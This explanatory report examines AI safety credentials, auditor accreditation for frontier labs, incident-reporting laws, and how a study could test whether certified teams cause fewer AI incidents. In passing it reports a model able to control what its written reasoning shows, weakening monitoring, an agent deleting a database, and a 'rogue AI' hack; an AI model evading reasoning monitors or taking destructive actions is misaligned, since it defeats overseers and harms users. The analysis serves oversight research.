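### Knowledge that goes out of date

If IAPP's yearly revisions each change a random 10 to 15 per cent of the AIGP exam, 19 to 28 per cent of it will have changed by a holder's first renewal. Holders don't take a new exam to renew. A new practice analysis every three years is enough for nursing because patients' bodies don't change between analyses.

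AI systems change, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the relevant test didn't exist yet. A practitioner who had learned to rely on the written reasoning for monitoring would have been following the best advice at the time.

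Some knowledge lasts much longer. The calculation about 300 clean tests will still be valid in ten years, and so will the reason for asking whether two safeguards depend on the same supplier. An exam could test these principles once and cover recent attacks and tools in short, frequent updates, modeled on the quarterly assessments for American internists. For AI, the difficulty would be finding experts to write a reliable set of new questions every three months.

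### AI models that can pass the exam

AI models have been able to pass professional exams for years. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated American bar exam. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested newer models on mock versions of the three exams for investment analysts. Several passed all three, and the best score on the first was 97.6 per cent. The third exam includes written answers about cases, so replacing recall questions with scenarios won't stop models from passing.

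People also cheat on exams. In 2022 the accounting firm EY paid a $100 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission after its auditors cheated by sharing answers on exams, including the ethics exam for an accounting licence. AI has since made cheating easier. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, announced in December 2025 that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because cheating methods were outpacing its safeguards. KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat on an internal test in a course on using AI.

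Of the AI credentials described earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance's TAISE is the most exposed to cheating because its exam is unsupervised and open-book. IAPP and ISACA supervise their exams but let candidates take them at home by webcam, an arrangement ACCA has mostly stopped allowing. Even a little cheating can devalue a credential. If 70 of 100 candidates are competent and pass, and 10 of the other 30 pass by cheating, one in eight credential holders isn't competent.

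Test centres can prevent most unauthorised use of AI during exams. But practitioners use AI at work, so a closed exam may not measure the right skills. If candidates may use a model, though, the exam could end up measuring the model's ability rather than theirs.

Siddique's theory suggests a way to test the person and the tool together. Analysts who start from an AI-written list of hazards tend to check the items on it and neglect hazards it omits. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60 to 70 per cent of their effort, but did not measure this. The theory also draws on a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help worsened performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities.

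In a supervised exam, candidates could first list a system's hazards without help, then revise their list after seeing an AI-written one that leaves out one serious hazard. Examiners could count the hazards that candidates found alone, the useful ones they adopted, and the correct ones they dropped because the AI hadn't mentioned them. The last count would be especially informative because a practitioner who drops a correct hazard in the exam may do the same at work.

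### Accrediting the auditors of frontier labs

Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts get access to confidential information and check a frontier lab's claims about safety and security. The auditors would look at the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and its decision-making. The proposal includes an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and with endorsements for specialties. A separate body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would oversee these auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

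Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will create demand for AI auditors. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Without some test of competence, a lab could choose the least demanding auditor available.

Accreditation wouldn't solve the problem of access. METR's investigators were able to spend six days at OpenAI because the company invited them, and better-qualified investigators would have faced the same redactions and limits on scope. Annual audits are also too infrequent when findings go out of date within weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring and new reviews after major changes. They describe four levels of assurance and say the top two aren't yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception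 by the company only at the highest level, so accreditation can't currently guarantee that an auditor is able to do so.

Financial auditing, the model for this proposal, also has a mixed record. EY's auditors cheated despite working under an official overseer, so accreditation alone did not make them honest, though the SEC's penalty may discourage others. Strict entry rules could also leave too few auditors for the work, and auditors depend on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues recognise both dangers. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between labs and auditors, and research into other ways to pay for audits.

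### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The British government wants to develop a profession of people who check AI systems, including those from outside frontier labs. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says it will convene a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. A scheme to certify or register individuals could follow. The government also promised £11 million for research into new assurance methods.

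Defining the skills before writing the exam is sensible, because an exam written first would be based on a guess about what those skills are. But a voluntary code can't bind a firm that ignores it. The firms most willing to join the consortium may already sell assurance services and would gain from a framework that matches them. The consortium could reduce the risk of favoring those firms by including people harmed by AI systems and by publishing the incidents behind each skill on its list.

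### A profile of five kinds of competence

Siddique divides safety competence into five parts: knowledge of how the system works, knowledge of safety standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of the setting, and judgment about risk. Few people are strong in all five, so safety depends on a team whose members complement one another. A credential based on this model would report a score for each part, so an employer could see, for example, that a team has three experts on standards but nobody who has investigated a failure.

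The published questions for today's AI exams would mostly fall under the first two parts. The model is useful for planning an exam because it would make that imbalance obvious, but it is much less useful for scoring one. Siddique accepts that the five parts tend to occur together in practice, and if they do, separate scores may add little to a single total. Each score would also be less reliable because it would rest on fewer questions. The theory comes from one researcher, who works on robots and other physical systems, and no exam data support it yet. A trial with a few hundred practitioners could show whether the five scores differ.

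### Certifying the workflow

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that professional credentials certify scarce human judgment, and that AI has made competent-looking judgment easy to produce. A licensed doctor may now sign a diagnosis that a model largely produced, so it's unclear what the licence certifies. Lovén suggests credentials for particular workflows that combine people and AI, audits of those workflows, or credentials that make the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Siddique also wants to qualify workflows instead of tools, because the same tool can improve or worsen an analysis depending on how people use it.

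This fits the incidents well. OpenAI's monitoring software worked, but the company's process left the July evaluations unmonitored. An assessor of the workflow could have noticed the gap, while an examiner of individual engineers probably couldn't have.

The argument has weaknesses. Lovén's aviation example, the type rating, qualifies a pilot to fly one kind of aircraft and is held in addition to a licence, so it supports narrower credentials for people better than it supports replacing such credentials. A workflow also changes whenever a company updates its model or switches supplier, so the certificate could go out of date even faster than an individual's knowledge. Strict liability would fall on whoever signs, so an employee who signs without the power to delay a launch would be blamed for other people's decisions.

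Certified workflows can also exist mainly on paper, like Columbia Gas's last plan review before the Merrimack Valley explosions. An assessor could check for this by running an incident drill for the whole team, planting a fault in a copy of the company's system and watching whether its staff and safeguards catch it.

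## How could anyone find out whether an AI credential predicts safer systems?

Researchers would have to follow thousands of AI systems, record who was responsible for each one, and compare how often the systems of certified and uncertified teams caused harm. Public incident databases and the new reporting laws don't supply these records. Companies hold the incident logs and certifying bodies hold the exam scores, so a study would need both to cooperate. Serious incidents are also rare, so the first useful results would probably come from planting faults and comparing how often certified and uncertified teams find them.

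### Matching systems to people

Suppose a few hundred firms agree to take part in a study. Each lists every AI system it has in use on 1 January, whether or not anyone on the system's team holds a credential, because firms that could choose which systems to enter would probably pick their best ones. A system in use for a year counts as one system-year.

For each system, the firm records who built it, who tested it, who approved its release, who monitors it and who may switch it off, and updates the list every month. Researchers could then measure certification by, for example, the share of the team that holds the credential, or whether the person who may switch the system off holds it. They should pick one main measure before they see any results. If the credential did not predict safety and they tried five unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they would have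 a 23 per cent chance of at least one.

Researchers should count a credential only from the day someone earns it. Some firms will send a team to take the exam after a bad incident. If researchers looked only at who was certified at the end of the year, they would count that incident against the credential, even though the incident came first. They also need to know who held the credential when the team designed the system, because passing an exam in June can't have improved a decision made in March.

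### What counts as an incident

According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, defines an incident as any claimed harm or near miss that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. A study needs a narrower definition that two assessors would apply in the same way. It could count events in which a system injured someone, cost someone more than a fixed sum, exposed private data, or led to a wrong decision that the firm had to reverse. It should count near misses separately, because the number recorded depends most on who is looking. A panel should classify each event from a description that leaves out the team's name and credentials.

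One fault can also hurt many people. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a single product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. If a pharmacy chatbot gives 500 customers the same wrong dose, the study should count one incident and use the 500 affected customers to measure its severity.

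Researchers comparing systems have to adjust for how heavily people use each one, how much damage it could do, whether it acts without human approval, how long it has been in use, which company's model it runs on, and how experienced the team is. They should not adjust for safeguards that certified staff may have added. If certified engineers prevent incidents by installing better monitoring, comparing only systems with equally good monitoring would hide that benefit.

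### How many systems?

The number depends on how often incidents happen and how much difference the credential makes. If *a* and *b* are the yearly incident rates in the two groups, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

system-years. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The formula assumes that incidents happen independently.

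Nobody has measured the real incident rates, so suppose that uncertified teams have 0.20 incidents per system-year and certified teams have 0.16, which is 20 per cent lower. The sum of the rates is 0.36 and the squared difference is 0.0016, so each group needs n = 7.84 × 0.36 / 0.0016 = 1,764 system-years. The uncertified group would have about 353 incidents and the certified group about 282.

Smaller effects need far larger studies. Detecting an 8 per cent fall in incidents, the same size as the difference in early deaths between patients of high-scoring and low-scoring internists, would take 11,760 system-years in each group. Studies of rarer incidents must also be larger. If each system has an average of 0.01 serious incidents a year, detecting a 20 per cent fall would take 35,280 system-years in each group.

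Systems in the same firm share managers, suppliers and security teams, so their incident rates are similar. If whole firms are either certified or uncertified, researchers have to multiply the sample size they would need for independent systems by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of systems per firm and *r* is the correlation between systems in the same firm. With 30 systems per firm and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45.

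| Change in incidents per system-year | System-years per group, no clustering | With clustering | Firms per group, followed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.16 | 1,764 | about 4,300 | about 144 |
| 0.20 to 0.184 | 11,760 | about 28,800 | about 960 |
| 0.01 to 0.008 | 35,280 | about 86,400 | about 2,900 |

The correlation would probably be lower for rare incidents, so the last row may overstate the penalty. Adding more systems from the same firms helps little. At a correlation of 0.05, a firm with 30 systems provides about as much information as 12 unrelated systems, and a firm with 1,000 provides about as much as 20. Recruiting more firms helps much more. The researchers could also avoid most of the penalty by comparing certified and uncertified teams within each firm.

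A study large enough to detect a large difference may still miss a smaller one. If 1,764 unrelated system-years in each group produced identical rates of 0.20, the confidence interval would still include differences of up to about 15 per cent in either direction, so the study could easily miss a benefit as large as the internists' 8 per cent.

### Certified teams may report more

Even a huge study can get the wrong answer if certified teams are better at noticing and reporting incidents. Suppose that uncertified teams have 0.20 incidents per system-year and report 60 per cent of them, while certified teams have 0.16 and report 80 per cent:

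| | True incidents per system-year | Share reported | Reported incidents per system-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified teams | 0.20 | 60% | 0.120 |
| Certified teams | 0.16 | 80% | 0.128 |

The certified teams look about 7 per cent worse even though they cause 20 per cent less harm. A team might also play down its incidents to make its credential look worthwhile, which would produce the opposite error.

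Researchers can reduce this bias by counting incidents recorded by sources other than the team, such as customer complaints, refunds, and alerts from software that runs the same way on every system. They can also plant known faults and measure the share that each group reports. In the example, dividing 0.120 by 0.6 and 0.128 by 0.8 recovers the true rates. The correction works only if teams are about as likely to report a planted fault as a real one.

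### What could stand in for rare incidents

Researchers could also give each team a copy of its own system with ten hidden faults, such as a wrong entry in a drug list, a filter that has stopped working, or an account with too much access, and measure the share it finds. If uncertified teams find 60 per cent of the faults and certified teams find 70 per cent, detecting the difference takes about 353 faults in each group (7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1²). Allowing for a correlation of 0.1 between faults given to the same team raises this to about 670 faults, or 67 teams in each group, which is feasible. However, teams that know about the test will look harder than usual, and finding a fault is only useful if someone then fixes it.

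Experts could also review the safety documents each team writes before a release, such as its list of hazards, test plan and stop condition, without knowing who is certified. Every system should have some of these documents. But an exam that teaches vocabulary may improve their wording more than the systems' safety, and the wording may reveal to reviewers who took the exam. Reviewers should therefore score specific omissions, such as failing to mention that two safeguards depend on the same supplier.

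A third possible measure is the time a team takes to detect and stop a failure. If a refund agent makes 100 wrong refunds an hour, a team that stops it after two hours prevents 800 more than a team that takes ten. Speed matters much less when an agent deletes a database in seconds, as Replit's did, because no one can react in time.

The researchers would need to check all three measures against real harm. They would score teams on each measure this year, count their incidents over the next few years, and see whether the teams that found more faults, wrote better documents or reacted faster had fewer incidents. This takes a large sample too, but other studies could then rely on the result.

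Training can also raise a score without reducing harm overall, as happened with the hazard course for young Californian drivers. So if preparing for an AI exam improves a team's score on planted faults, the researchers also need to check whether its incidents fall.

### Four ways to compare teams

| Design | Comparison | Main bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scores within one firm | Systems run by higher and lower scorers | Stronger staff may get harder systems, and careful people may score higher |
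| Staggered introduction | Certified teams and teams still waiting, in the same months | Teams learn from one another, and other reforms may arrive with the exam |
| Random offers | Teams with and without a paid exam place | Teams that ignore the offer dilute the effect |
| Starting from incidents | Systems with and without a serious incident | Known incidents may be untypical, and the comparison systems may differ in other ways |

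Comparing scores with outcomes inside one firm is the cheapest design. It removes differences between employers and tests whether the score predicts anything, which is what an employer hiring an engineer wants to know. But few firms run enough systems. A firm with 200 systems could compare the 100 run by higher scorers with the 100 run by lower scorers. If the two halves differed by 20 per cent, as in the first calculation above, the firm would need nearly 18 years to collect 1,764 system-years for each. Pooling data from several firms would shorten this, provided the researchers still compared people within each firm. The scores would also come only from people who passed, unless the issuer shared the results of those who failed.

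A firm that has already decided to certify everyone can stagger the introduction, for example by certifying ten of its 40 teams each quarter. Comparing certified teams with those still waiting in the same quarter removes the effect of a new model or a busy season that affects everyone. The firm should choose the order at random. If managers start with the teams that had the worst recent year, those teams will probably improve anyway, because part of a very bad year is bad luck. The comparison ends once the last team certifies, so slow benefits may not show up.

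Random offers give the best evidence on whether the credential itself reduces harm, because chance decides which teams get an offer. Researchers choose teams by lot, offer them free exam places and paid study time, and compare all the teams that got an offer with all those that didn't.

A trial that offers certification to some teams is weaker when teams ignore the offer, as many learner drivers did when researchers offered them hazard training. Suppose that 60 per cent of teams with an offer become certified, as do 10 per cent of the rest. If certification cuts incidents from 0.20 to 0.16 per system-year, the average rates are 0.176 with an offer and 0.196 without. The difference is 0.02 instead of 0.04, so the sample has to be about four times as large, roughly 7,300 system-years in each group. The researchers can recover the full effect by dividing the difference in incidents by the difference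 in certification (0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04). This assumes that the offer affects incidents only by leading people to certify, but paid study time might help a team even if nobody sits the exam.

For very rare incidents, it is more practical to start with the incidents and work backwards. Researchers would collect systems that had a serious incident, match each with four similar systems that had none, and check which teams were certified beforehand. If half of all teams are certified and certification cuts serious incidents by 20 per cent, they would need about 790 incidents and roughly 3,900 systems in all. Following every system over time would take more than 70,000 system-years. Working backwards requires less record-keeping, but researchers would still have to find 790 serious incidents.

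### What California and New York will collect

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026) require frontier developers to report serious AI incidents to the state. Frontier developers are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
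|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model | The same |
| Public access | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law |
| First anonymised summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

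Neither law requires the developer to report who built or tested the model, what qualifications they had, or how many systems it runs without incident. Researchers therefore could not link a report to a credential, and they probably won't see the reports anyway. California's summary goes to the legislature and the governor, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official schedule, lists no report filed so far.

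There may also be very few reports, because California counts only four kinds of critical incident. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, and each counts only if someone is injured or dies. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

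The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fell outside all four. The state said the break-in did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself disclosed the event and later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Because the law missed the best-known AI incident of the year, it can't supply the hundreds of cases that a study needs.

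New York could collect more information, since its office may require developers to submit further details after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). The reports would be much more useful if the office also asked who approved the release, who could have stopped the system and what credentials they held. New York may also pass reports to other government bodies, and Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes sharing them between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing would help officials, who could run or commission a study, more than it would help independent academics.

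A federal law might replace both. The proposed FRONTIER Act would set national rules for incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, says that three of its four reporting triggers require no harm, so it would probably produce more reports than the state laws. But the post notes that the bill requires little detail in each report and gives officials no power to investigate. In September 2026, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

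European reports may contain more about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under that draft, companies that sign the code would give authorities the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The analysis could show whether one person's mistake mattered, though it would also go to regulators, not the public.

The state laws also cover the wrong population for studying most of today's credentials, because they apply to developers of frontier models. Typical candidates for an exam in AI governance work at places like a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool or a shop that runs a refund agent.

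### Public databases

Anyone can use the public incident databases, which cover ordinary companies too. At the time of the *Pragmatic classification framework*, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both rely mainly on news articles. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that this reliance favours novel or emotional stories over technical incidents in which nobody dies.

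Incident databases don't record how many systems ran without trouble, so they can't provide a rate. If one firm has 12 recorded incidents across 400 systems and another has three across 30, the first has more incidents but a lower rate, at 0.03 per system compared with 0.10. Famous companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked 1,901 incidents to companies' financial filings. It excluded OpenAI from its main sample because the company is private, but found that Alphabet was the only listed company with more incidents than OpenAI.

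The study does show that researchers can match public incidents to companies. They could then ask each company which of its staff worked on the system, but companies have little reason to answer, especially if someone is suing them. The databases would be more useful for finding cases to work backwards from than for comparing companies.

### Firms' own logs

Firms' internal logs are the only source likely to contain all the necessary data, because a firm knows which systems it runs, who works on them, how heavily customers use them and what went wrong. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that outsiders can't analyse records that developers keep to themselves.

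A trusted third party could solve part of this problem. It would match candidates' names, scores and exam dates from the certifying body with staff lists and incident records from the firms, then remove the names and give researchers the result. Certifying bodies could easily ask candidates for consent when they register, but it would be hard to get years later. The contracts should also let the researchers publish whatever they find, since the certifying body wants to sell its credential and the firms want to protect their reputations.

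Logs will miss incidents that staff are unwilling to report. As *Congress moves at tech pace* describes, aviation addresses this by almost always giving immunity from discipline to people who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss. AI firms could adopt the same rule for certified and uncertified staff before the study begins. If they introduced it halfway through, reported incidents would probably rise for everyone, and a team that had just been certified would seem to have become more dangerous.
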